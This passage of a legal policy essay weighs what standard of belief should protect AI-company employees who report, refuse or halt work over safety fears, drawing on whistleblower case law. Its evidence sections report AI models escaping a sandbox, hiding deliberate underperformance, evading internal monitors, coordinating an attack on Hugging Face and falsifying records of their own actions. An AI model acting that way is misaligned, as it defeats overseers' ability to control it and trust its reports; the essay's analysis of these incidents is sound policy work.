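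The sergeant could cite Directive 3000.09, since a soldier may challenge an order for conflicting with a superior source of law. However, the directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment is flexible, and a commander who had reviewed the intercept could claim to have met it. A mistake about facts might give the sergeant a better defense than a mistake about law. The Manual recognizes some honest mistakes of fact, so a sergeant who truly believed that the screen showed a school bus could argue that the order would have been criminal on those facts. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument after *New*.

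If there is time, the sergeant should report the error rate, ask what other evidence supports the strike and request advice from a military lawyer. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act protects service members' reports to an inspector general and other listed recipients, and applies much the same reasonable-belief test as the law for civilian staff. Rockwood's case shows that filing a complaint does not excuse a soldier's later conduct.

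A German sergeant could refuse the same orders on grounds of conscience, but would have to present the objection as a moral decision, such as "I can't kill people on evidence this weak." Saying "The software is wrong 15 percent of the time" would only give an assessment of risk, much like the petty officer's view of the vaccine. The sergeant's case is closer to Pfaff's because the sergeant fears for strangers, while the petty officer feared for himself. If the judges believed the sergeant, the army would have to offer other work, even if the update had fixed the fault.

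## What makes a fear of AI reasonable when experts disagree?

Many of these protections depend on whether a danger was real enough to justify the worker's fear. That is hard to judge with AI because the harm may be improbable, enormous and unprecedented, and experts disagree about it. In whistleblower cases, American courts have asked employees to identify a particular danger and show that it could plausibly cause harm before long, but not to give a precise probability. An employee can do that even when other experts disagree, but probably not by citing a general fear of AI.

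### The police chief who warned about staffing

Teresa Chambers was chief of the U.S. Park Police, who patrol parks, monuments and some highways around Washington, D.C. In November 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter that her force's shortage of money and officers put the public at risk. The Post published her remarks on December 2, and her agency put her on leave three days later. It fired her in July 2004, citing six charges of misconduct. She argued that the Whistleblower Protection Act covered her remarks because they revealed a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

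The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) rejected Chambers's claim, calling it a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the board had wrongly applied a test meant for claims of gross mismanagement. A warning about danger can qualify for protection even if it concerns a debatable policy. This matters for AI because most disputes about AI safety are also disputes about policy.

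The court told the board to consider three factors:

- how likely the danger is to result in harm;
- when the harm may occur;
- how serious the consequences would be.

Likelihood and timing help show whether a danger is specific, and the consequences show whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify, and a harm expected soon counts for more than one in the distant future.

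After the board ruled against Chambers again, the Federal Circuit applied the factors itself in *Chambers v. DOI* (2010). She had told the reporter that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the act protected this statement because traffic accidents are a serious danger, she had named a cause, and the harm had already happened. Her expertise in public safety made her belief more reasonable, and her supervisor accepted that staffing could affect traffic safety. The act did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because a budget figure does not describe a danger. The board ordered her reinstatement in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (MSPB 2011), seven years after the interview.

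Chambers could point to accidents on a particular road. An AI engineer will often warn about something that has never happened, but the court also accepts "detailed circumstances" that make harm likely. In one of its examples, a body armor designer complained that real mines were far more powerful than those the Army had asked him to design for. The board protected his complaint because soldiers who relied on the armor would be in grave danger. An engineer who shows that a safeguard was built for a much weaker model could make a similar argument.

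A danger can be substantial without threatening many people. In a case about poor security at a hospital, the MSPB found the prospect of injury to staff serious enough. SB 53 sets a much higher threshold, requiring a risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage.

### Whether a vast harm can make up for a low probability

*Chambers* does not settle whether the severity of a danger can make up for its low likelihood. If likelihood bears on whether a danger is specific, and consequences on whether it is substantial, an employer can argue that a danger must pass both tests separately, so the scale of a possible catastrophe would not help show that it is specific. The employee can answer that the court called these factors a guide, and that people normally consider what is at stake when deciding whether a risk is too improbable to worry about. The employee's reading seems better,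 since most people would ignore a 1 percent chance of rain but refuse to board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing.

Courts in other areas of law have accepted a low probability of harm when the harm was grave. Asylum seekers in the United States, for example, must have a "well-founded fear" of persecution. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that persecution need not be more likely than not, and that a 10 percent chance of being shot or tortured could be enough.

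A 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, dealt with even smaller probabilities. The federal workplace-safety agency could restrict benzene only if it posed a significant risk. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance was. He required the agency to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, but the chance of anyone dying could still be small. Lawyers in an AI case can easily confuse the standard of proof with the likelihood of harm. An employee who must prove a claim on the balance of probabilities does not thereby have to prove that a disaster will probably happen.

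Neither case interprets a whistleblower statute, so an employer could dispute their relevance. But the choice of reading can decide a case. Suppose an engineer reasonably believes that releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths, which is the average over many such releases, although in 99 out of 100 of them nobody would die.

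The table compares this risk with three others. It assumes each disaster is a single incident of a kind SB 53 covers, with no injured survivors and little property damage. No statute sets a limit for expected deaths, so the third column uses SB 53's figure of 50.

| Risk | Harm more likely than not? | More than 50 expected deaths? | SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths | No | Yes: 100 | Yes, if 1 percent is material |
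| 60 percent chance of 40 deaths | Yes | No: 24 | No, because 40 deaths are too few |
| 1 percent chance of 60 deaths | No | No: 0.6 | Yes, if 1 percent is material |
| One-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths | No | Yes: 1,000 | Doubtful, because the chance may be too remote |

The first reading would exclude nearly every warning about a catastrophe, including some that any sensible company would want to hear. It has some support in the British ruling in *Kraus v. Penna*. Personnel Today's *This week's case round-up* explains that the ruling required more than a possibility or a risk. The Court of Appeal later rejected part of that ruling.

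A test based on expected harm accounts for the size of a possible disaster, but an employee could pass it by imagining a large enough one. In the last row, a disaster with an invented probability of one in a million outweighs a well-documented danger to 40 people.

SB 53's threshold applies to the size of the possible disaster, not to that size multiplied by its probability, though the risk must be foreseeable and material. A 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths should qualify, since most industries would treat such a risk as an emergency. But SB 53 also requires a "specific and substantial danger", which closely resembles the phrase in federal whistleblower law. A California court might therefore draw on *Chambers* and ask whether the disaster depends on improbable conditions. No court appears to have decided which reading applies to AI.

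### When nobody agrees on the probability

In practice, the court will not have an agreed figure of 1 percent. In the running example, the engineer's test suggests that a model evades monitoring. The engineer might think there is a 50 percent chance that the test is right and, if it is, a 2 percent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That makes 1 percent overall, or 100 expected deaths. The skeptical colleague accepts the 2 percent but thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the test is right, which makes 10 expected deaths. Their disagreement about one test moves the estimate from well above 50 expected deaths to well below 50. More testing could settle that disagreement, but the 2 percent is a guess about an event with no precedent.

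The Institute for Law & AI worries that this difficulty will discourage people from reporting, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets a high threshold that is hard to calculate. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, written about an early draft, asks whether a worker would lose protection if the damage later turned out to be below $1 billion. It points out that something that ends in catastrophe may at first just "look odd". Under the final wording, a later, lower estimate should not matter if the worker had reasonable cause to believe the risk was catastrophic when reporting it. A worker who expected $500 million in damage all along would have no such protection.

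An employee can describe a danger specifically without giving a precise probability. The parkway statement gave no odds of a crash, but it named a place, a cause and a consequence. An AI engineer can likewise say which model is involved, what it did, which systems it will be able to access and who could be hurt. Someone who says only that advanced AI may escape human control is describing what the board has called an "ill-defined peril".

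The word "imminent", which appears in the necessity defense and some rules on refusing work, is harder to satisfy. A coalition of state attorneys general has applied it to AI, asserting after the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI's failure to ensure its products were safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm", according to the Iowa Attorney General. But that is an accusation, and an imminent risk is not quite the same as an imminent harm. A ship that leaves port with a bomb set to explode next week poses a risk now, although nobody will die for days. An engineer could argue that releasing a model is similar if nobody can recall it afterward. That argument should help under *Chambers*, where timing is only one factor, but it is weaker where a rule requires the harm itself to be imminent.

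### Evidence from the developer's own tests

A company will find its own documents harder to dismiss than an employee's opinion. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which it had not assigned to any earlier model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. The rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with little human help. In one test, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. An OpenAI employee who fears that Astra could carry out a serious cyberattack is therefore not speculating about what it can do.

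The rating doesn't measure how likely such an attack is. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, so an employee who relies on the rating has to explain why the safeguards fall short, or why a particular instruction weakens them. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to switch off Astra's monitoring for a weekend to speed up an experiment. The engineer's fear would have strong support, because OpenAI has said that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The rating would not help an employee who refused to translate Astra's help pages, because translating them doesn't weaken the safeguards.

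An employer and an employee can sometimes use the same test result to support opposing positions. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can point to the improvement, while an employee can point out that Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve. Neither figure measures the overall risk, because other safeguards may stop requests that the model does not refuse.

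OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, is more relevant to the engineer's test. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, can hide that it is deliberately underperforming, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. This makes a result like the engineer's more believable, but OpenAI mostly found such behavior when it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. The engineer would still need evidence that this particular model evades monitoring without being told to.

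### Evidence from incidents and outside investigations

Harm that has already happened is especially persuasive, as it was for Chambers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. A manager could once have called a fear of such behavior far-fetched. According to The Decoder, METR has separately documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

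METR disclosed that its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. Its review did not cover the earlier incidents during training, and OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR noted any important removals. These limits would matter more if an employee had to prove how often agents misbehave. The findings give strong support to an employee who has to show only that a fear is reasonable, because outside specialists had access to more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts and concluded for themselves that the agents had coordinated the attack.

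The company's best reply would be that circumstances have changed. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. In a new test that OpenAI based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without those safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

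An employee therefore has to connect the past incident to the present work. The worker in the hospital case linked security gaps to at least two occasions when patients had threatened staff. An AI engineer might show that a new experiment uses the same kind of shared software store where OpenAI's agents set up their message board, and that nobody has isolated the store's users from one another.

KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law covers only certain kinds of harm and excludes the type of safety test OpenAI was running. These limits don't prevent an employee from citing the break-in as evidence that a similar experiment is dangerous.

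### What expert disagreement proves

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports this estimate alongside one of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, puts the chance below 0.01 percent, according to the JLW Newsletter (2026).

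These figures are judgments, and Axios points out that within a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A judge might well refuse to treat them as proof that the danger exists, but they would be more useful as evidence that a reasonable specialist can fear it. An AI company would struggle to argue that no competent researcher could hold a belief that the head of a leading safety team has stated publicly. LeCun's disagreement would not change that, because the test of reasonable belief allows more than one reasonable answer.

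But Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as Gaydio reports. He fears superintelligence, which could emerge if AI systems build ever more capable successors. He would probably disagree with an employee who cited his estimate to justify refusing to work on a routine update to a current chatbot. The estimate would better support an engineer whose manager orders an experiment in which a model designs its own successor without human review. Even then, the engineer would need some evidence that this experiment could produce a dangerous system.

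The same problem would remain even if every expert agreed with Hubinger, because a consensus about AI in general is little evidence that a particular instruction is dangerous. Grace Pierce lost her case partly because she could show only that saccharin was controversial, and the miners in *Gateway Coal* needed objective evidence about their own mine.

### An ordinary person or a specialist

The outcome may also depend on whether the court imagines an ordinary person or an expert in the employee's place. An ordinary person might panic at the word "Critical" without knowing what OpenAI means by it, or see nothing alarming in a small statistical difference that would worry an expert.

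American law tends to give weight to an employee's expertise. The test in *Sylvester* refers to someone with the employee's training and experience, and the court in *Chambers* counted the employee's expertise in her favor. British tribunals also consider what an insider knows. In *Korashi v. Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board*, an appeal tribunal gave the example of a healthy young man who dies during routine surgery. A layperson might reasonably suspect negligence, but an experienced surgeon who knows the operation's risks and what happened in the theater might have no reasonable basis for suspecting it.

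Insiders can also see a danger that outsiders would miss. Dr. Niall Armes warned his company's new owners of a "Black Swan event" involving a flu test. He says everyone concerned would have understood this to mean a catastrophe such as a product recall, because the test could give false results. In *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal judge agreed that tribunals should interpret the law broadly and avoid setting technical traps for sincere workers. The worker's belief must still be both genuine and reasonable.

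A specialist with the same access to information as the employee is the better standard for AI, provided that the court asks whether such a person *could* share the fear. If the court asked what most specialists think, a worker would lose protection merely for being in the minority, as people who first notice a new danger usually are. Like the disinterested observer in *Lachance*, the specialist should know only what the employee knew or could easily have found out. Otherwise a company could withhold reassuring test results from an engineer and later use them to show that the engineer's fear was unreasonable.

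This standard should not exclude staff without technical training. A recruiter who reads an alarming report can't repeat the test but can ask someone qualified to explain it. In *Hall v Paragon Finance* (National Archives, 2024), a British employment tribunal thought at an early stage that a regulator's advice had helped to make a worker's belief reasonable. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted California to set up an advisory service to help staff judge the scale of a risk, and to protect staff who consulted it. SB 53's whistleblower provisions include no such service.

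The engineer in the running example has the training but must take the colleague's objection seriously. Suppose the model opened forbidden files in 26 of 200 trials when the oversight software was off, and in none of 200 when it was on. The colleague suspects switching off the software also changed the file permissions, so the model could not tell which files were forbidden. If the engineer corrects the permissions, repeats the test and still sees the behavior in 22 of 200 trials, a specialist could reasonably believe the model evades monitoring, even if the colleague remains unconvinced. To show a catastrophic risk under SB 53, the engineer would also have to explain how that behavior could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Opening forbidden files on an isolated test machine would not be enough, but a plan to connect the model to hospital networks the following week might be.

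## Which standard of belief should protect which act?

Reasonable belief is the best general standard, because it protects careful people who turn out to be wrong. An honest hunch should be enough for an internal report, since the company can easily check it. Interference and public disclosure should require more, but mostly through extra conditions, such as an urgent danger and no safer way to act, rather than a requirement that the worker be right. Reformers have argued for parts of this scale, and the rest is inference.

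### What reformers have proposed

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* suggests protecting anyone who believes in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" potential danger to the public. It cites an Illinois statute that protects employees on the same basis. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, commenting on an early draft of SB 53, also wanted the law to cover every report except those made in bad faith.

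Some people who use the phrase "good faith" support a reasonable-belief standard instead. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter in which 22 groups urge Congress to protect people who come forward "in good faith", but the bill they endorse requires a reasonable belief. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest wording to the group that mentions good faith but recommends the federal test of what a person "reasonably believes".

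The Initiative's own position has also shifted. Its July 2026 guide, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), keeps the good-faith standard for internal reports but otherwise requires that a reasonable person with similar expertise "would believe the same". A "could believe" test would be safer for workers who hold a minority view.

On refusals, the guide recommends protecting a worker who rejects an order that "would require violating law", which seems to mean the order must actually be illegal. Thirteen days later Gitau and colleagues, with Koch again a co-author, proposed protecting anyone who "reasonably believes" an order would require breaking the law. They cite the statute for federal employees as precedent, but its clause on refusals doesn't include the words "reasonably believes", so they are asking Congress for something new.

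For public disclosure, Gitau and colleagues would require more than reasonable belief. The worker would also need to have reported the problem and seen no adequate action within a reasonable period, or to reasonably believe either that the danger is imminent and serious or that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. Disclosing classified information would not be protected. Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the United States, although federal employees already have a version of it for unclassified information.

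Henry Wu would change what the belief is about, protecting workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). This standard suits dangers whose probability nobody can state, because the worker has to judge only whether speaking up would help. It might also protect trivial concerns, since almost any warning could reduce a risk slightly.

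### Do easier standards attract false reports?

Few of these reformers openly advocate protecting employees only when a violation actually occurred. The best argument for this standard is that standards that are easier to meet invite abuse. In a 1996 study of New York City's government, Frank Anechiarico and James Jacobs wrote that some "incompetent, or otherwise poorly performing employees" file whistleblower claims to keep their jobs for as long as possible. Bigus and Momsen (2023), who surveyed the economic research, also note that protection may encourage claims without merit.

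*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) tested this worry in a laboratory. Participants played an employer who could break the rules, an employee who could report it, and a prosecutor who could investigate. The employer gained by dismissing less productive employees, so those employees had a reason to report falsely if a report would save their jobs. In one version, protection was "belief-based", and filing a report was enough to protect the employee. In another, it was "fact-based", and applied only if an investigation confirmed wrongdoing.

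Belief-based protection produced more true reports and more false ones, and the false reports were a bigger problem than the researchers' theory had predicted. Prosecutors became less responsive to reports, and misbehavior did not fall as expected. Fact-based protection led to fewer false reports, fewer unnecessary investigations and less misbehavior.

The experiment is good evidence that protection without scrutiny can backfire, but only weak evidence against a reasonable-belief standard. It counted every report as reasonable and did not let the employer dismiss a protected employee for any reason. In practice, a court would examine the grounds for the belief, and an employer can still fire a poor performer by proving that it would have done so without the report. Employees in the experiment also made false claims to keep their jobs, not because they were honestly mistaken about an uncertain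 danger. The engineer in the running example can't know whether an investigation will confirm the disputed test, and might well say nothing if protection depended on being right.

Poor performers could still exploit California's 90-day presumption of retaliation, which Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy. An employee who expects a bad review could file a report the week before it. The company's best answer would be evidence that predates the report, such as earlier reviews.

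Official figures on failed complaints don't measure how many were false. OSHA investigates retaliation complaints under many federal laws. It decided 27,921 cases from 2006 to 2016 and dismissed 56 percent of them, according to *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), a revised version of the same study. OSHA can dismiss a complaint because the worker filed too late or because the firing had another cause. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Workers whose cases were dismissed for that reason may still have been right about the fraud.

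Regulators also receive many tips that lead nowhere. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. That is roughly one award for every 530 tips, but this ratio doesn't measure false reports either, because the SEC pays only when a tip leads to a large enough penalty. The workload is still a real problem. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, or about 500 to 830 tips per employee that year.

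An AI office would have far fewer reports to read. The AI Whistleblower Initiative estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people could be in a position to make the reports that the draft of SB 53 covered. If 2,000 people could report and 2 percent of them raised one false alarm each year, the office would receive 40 false alarms a year.

Beri and Baker also studied 30 prominent whistleblowers, nearly all of them insiders. At least 87 percent seemed to have some moral motive, and at least a third also held a grudge. The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how often reports are false, but it does show that someone with a grudge can be right. Lawmakers who choose good faith should therefore define it as honest belief, without requiring pure motives. Between 57 and 67 percent of the group suffered retaliation, so reporting seems a risky way to protect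 one's job.

### Weighing the cost of a mistake

The case for a sliding scale, in which stronger acts need stronger justification, can be written as an inequality. Let p be the probability that the worker's fear is correct, C the harm that acting would cause if the fear is wrong, and L the loss that acting would prevent if it is right. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if p is greater than C / (C + L).

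Suppose the feared disaster would cost $1 billion. If a mistaken internal report wastes $1,000 of a manager's time, reporting is worthwhile even when the chance of disaster is one in a million. Halting a run on 10,000 rented chips for two weeks, at $2 an hour each, would cost $6.72 million, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were about 0.7 percent or higher.

Both thresholds are low, and a person who imagines a large enough disaster could use the formula to justify almost any act. The mistake is to count the whole loss as a benefit of the halt. If a report would have prevented the disaster nine times out of ten, the halt adds only $100 million of expected benefit, and the threshold rises to about 6 percent. It rises to 40 percent if a report would work 99 times out of 100.

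A drastic act is therefore hardest to justify when a milder one would probably work. That is a good reason for the law to require workers to raise the problem first, or to show that there was no time, but not to require them to be right. An engineer can find out before acting whether a manager has answered a warning, but often can't find out whether a disputed test will prove valid.

### The unilateralist's curse

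Large teams give another reason for caution. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". If any member of a group can take an action alone, the group will take it too often, because the person who acts is usually one who overestimates its benefits.

If 100 employees work on a safe model and each has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous, the chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. The chance that at least one acts on a false alarm is the remaining 87 percent. That chance falls to 60 percent if two must agree before anyone acts, and to 5 percent if five must agree.

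The harm from this mistake depends on the act. If the employees who make it file reports, the company receives two false reports on average, and the people who read them can reject them. If one of those employees publishes the model's weights, the other 99 can't undo the release. Refusal is closer to reporting, because colleagues can usually continue the work.

Requiring any second colleague to agree is a weak safeguard, since a group of 100 will often contain two people who have made the same mistake. Requiring approval from one designated reviewer is much better. If that reviewer also has an independent 2 percent chance of misjudging the model, the chance of a mistaken act falls to 2 percent of 87 percent, or 1.7 percent.

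But requiring agreement also means missing some real dangers. If only three employees see a truly alarming result, and each has an even chance of recognizing it, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will, but only a 50 percent chance that at least two will.

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but colleagues who share evidence rarely do. If all 100 rely on one faulty test and interpret it identically, they will be right or wrong together. The chance that anyone acts on a false alarm then falls to 2 percent, but a second opinion doesn't help because the second person will repeat any mistake the first one made. In the running example, one colleague who corrected the file permissions and reran the test would provide a better check than ten who read the original result.

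Bostrom and his co-authors argue that people in this situation should be readier to defer to the group. But inside a company, colleagues' silence is poor evidence that the danger an engineer fears is not real. Beri and Baker found that at least 43 percent of their whistleblowers had been influenced by fear of retaliation, and at least 40 percent by doubt that anyone would act. Better protection for reports would make colleagues' silence more informative and lone action less necessary.

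### A scale from reports to interference

The table applies this reasoning to each act. The last column separates published proposals from inference.

| Act | Belief | Further conditions | Whose proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Honest belief | None | AI Whistleblower Initiative |
| Report to an authority | Reasonable belief | None | Ganz and Koch; the Institute for Law & AI would accept good faith |
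| Refusal | Reasonable belief that the order is unlawful or seriously dangerous | Explain the objection and offer to do other work | Gitau and colleagues for unlawful orders; the rest is inference |
| Public disclosure | Reasonable belief | Official channels have failed, would be futile or are too slow; the worker leaves out details that others could misuse | Gitau and colleagues; leaving out details is inference |
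| Interference | Reasonable belief, based on evidence that others can check | Serious and imminent harm; nobody with authority is available; the worker chooses a reversible step and hands over control at once | Inference from the necessity defense |

A company that invites employees to report hunches should not be free to punish them for doing so. The first row would therefore close the gap that the Institute for Law & AI criticizes in SB 53, which lets employees report honest hunches through an internal channel but does not protect them from retaliation for those reports.

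AI companies do not appear to have publicly argued for a stricter standard of belief. The Institute for Law & AI observes that whistleblower laws have been less controversial than expected, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. Of the industry's concerns, it takes the loss of trade secrets most seriously. A law that protected every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one employee with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research.

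If companies insist, the Institute would protect only reports to a secure government office or hotline. Bullock and Arnold add that such an office would help the government act on what it learns. This approach is sensible for model weights and test methods, but making one office the only protected recipient would be risky. Federal employees already depend on an Office of Special Counsel whose head the president can dismiss. The public can also learn that a model evades monitoring without learning how, which is why, in the table, workers are asked to leave out such details instead of being barred from disclosure.

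Another objection, which the government raised in the air marshal's case, is that private judgment would replace accountable decisions. This objection is weak against a report, because the recipient still makes the decision. It is also fairly weak against refusal, because a manager can usually give the task to somebody else, although a project may stall if only one person has the necessary skills. It is strongest against someone who halts a run or publishes a file, since that person decides for everyone. But executives at a private AI company answer mainly to investors, so a report to a public authority can make the eventual decision more accountable.

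Lawmakers could instead base protection on the company's own rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that releasing a model without following the company's safety policy may break no law. Bullock and Arnold thought an earlier draft seemed to protect only reports of such policy violations, and warned that companies would respond by writing weaker policies. SB 53 creates some of the same incentive, because a developer that promises less in its framework gives its staff fewer violations to report. Protecting reports and refusals based on danger would reduce that incentive.

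The scale is harder to follow than a single test, particularly for someone under stress. For instance, an engineer who emails, "This result worries me, and I won't continue until someone reviews it," is both reporting and refusing, and a court would have to judge the two acts separately. The table limits this difficulty by using reasonable belief for every act except an internal report.

### Stopping work for an hour

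A company can also reduce the need to judge anyone's belief by giving staff authority to stop work briefly. On Toyota's production lines, anyone who suspects a safety or quality problem can pull a cord that halts production while colleagues deal with it.

Hastings-Woodhouse adapts the idea for a hypothetical government project to build highly advanced AI. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking a designated colleague, who would be kept away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have an hour to justify the halt in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would have the final say. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to give the board evidence that continuing was safe.

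The unilateralist's curse matters much less if a halt ends after an hour unless someone else extends it. If each of 100 employees had a 2 percent chance of wrongly halting a run, there would be two false halts on average. Two lost hours on 10,000 chips, at $2 an hour each, would cost $40,000, or about 0.2 percent of the cost of a six-week run, not counting the cost of restarting.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that an insider could use the power for sabotage. She describes an alternative in which staff request a pause and a risk team quickly reviews the request. That would prevent some abuse but might be too slow for a model that is already escaping. Requiring senior approval after the first hour seems the better compromise, provided the company also investigates anyone who repeatedly stops runs without a plausible reason.

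At private companies, an honest belief should be enough to protect an employee for the first hour of a halt, though this is an inference from her proposal. The company has authorized the halt and can easily reverse it, and an employee who worries about meeting a legal standard may wait too long.

### Moving to other work

A right to reassignment would let a worker leave a project without proving that it was dangerous. The reformers above do not propose one, but Germany's courts gave Major Pfaff something similar when they required the army to offer him work that his conscience allowed. American employers already have to accommodate a sincere religious objection to a task unless doing so would substantially burden the business. Congress or a state could extend that approach to serious safety objections.

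Such a right to transfer would have suited Grace Pierce, whose employer had other research for her to do. It would be less useful at a small startup, which might have no other project. It could also make a dangerous project worse, because if the most worried engineers all transfer, those who remain will be the least likely to notice or report a problem. The company should therefore record each transferred worker's reasons and send them to whoever reviews the project's safety. The worker must also be the one who chooses to move, since managers can use unwanted transfers as retaliation.

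### A quick ruling and confidential advice

Unlike reassignment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for technical disagreements might settle who is right. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, an employee can take a safety dispute to a three-person panel, ideally of experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal the result. She recommends a similar panel for AI staff and would let a representative present the case so that the employee could stay anonymous.

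For a private company, the panel should come from outside and rule within a few days. Ganz and Koch recommend deadlines for investigations and cite the EU's rule that authorities respond within three months, but many training runs would be over by then. They also want agencies that receive reports to have access to technical experts, and the panel would need the same access to rule both quickly and reliably.

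The law could make protection depend on the panel's ruling, although this goes beyond the published proposals. If the panel found the engineer's belief reasonable, the company could not punish a refusal, even if later tests proved the engineer wrong. If it found the belief unreasonable, the engineer would know before risking their job. The panel could also decide whether a safety framework required a pause, which a Californian who refuses an order must now judge alone.

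Beri and Baker recommend an official body that would tell potential whistleblowers, before they start a formal dispute, whether they have reasonable cause. They cite a study in which half of 26 people who had exposed fraud at drug companies reported stress-related health problems, and they suggest that such stress impairs judgment. A negative answer from the body could prevent a false alarm, and a positive one would help the worker show later that their belief was reasonable.

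A private service called Third Opinion, run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, already lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts whom the insider and the Initiative choose together. Because the insider must not reveal confidential information, the experts could tell the engineer whether switching off oversight software might also change file permissions, but they could not inspect the test itself. An official adviser with a duty of secrecy could inspect it, if the law protected the engineer for sharing the files.
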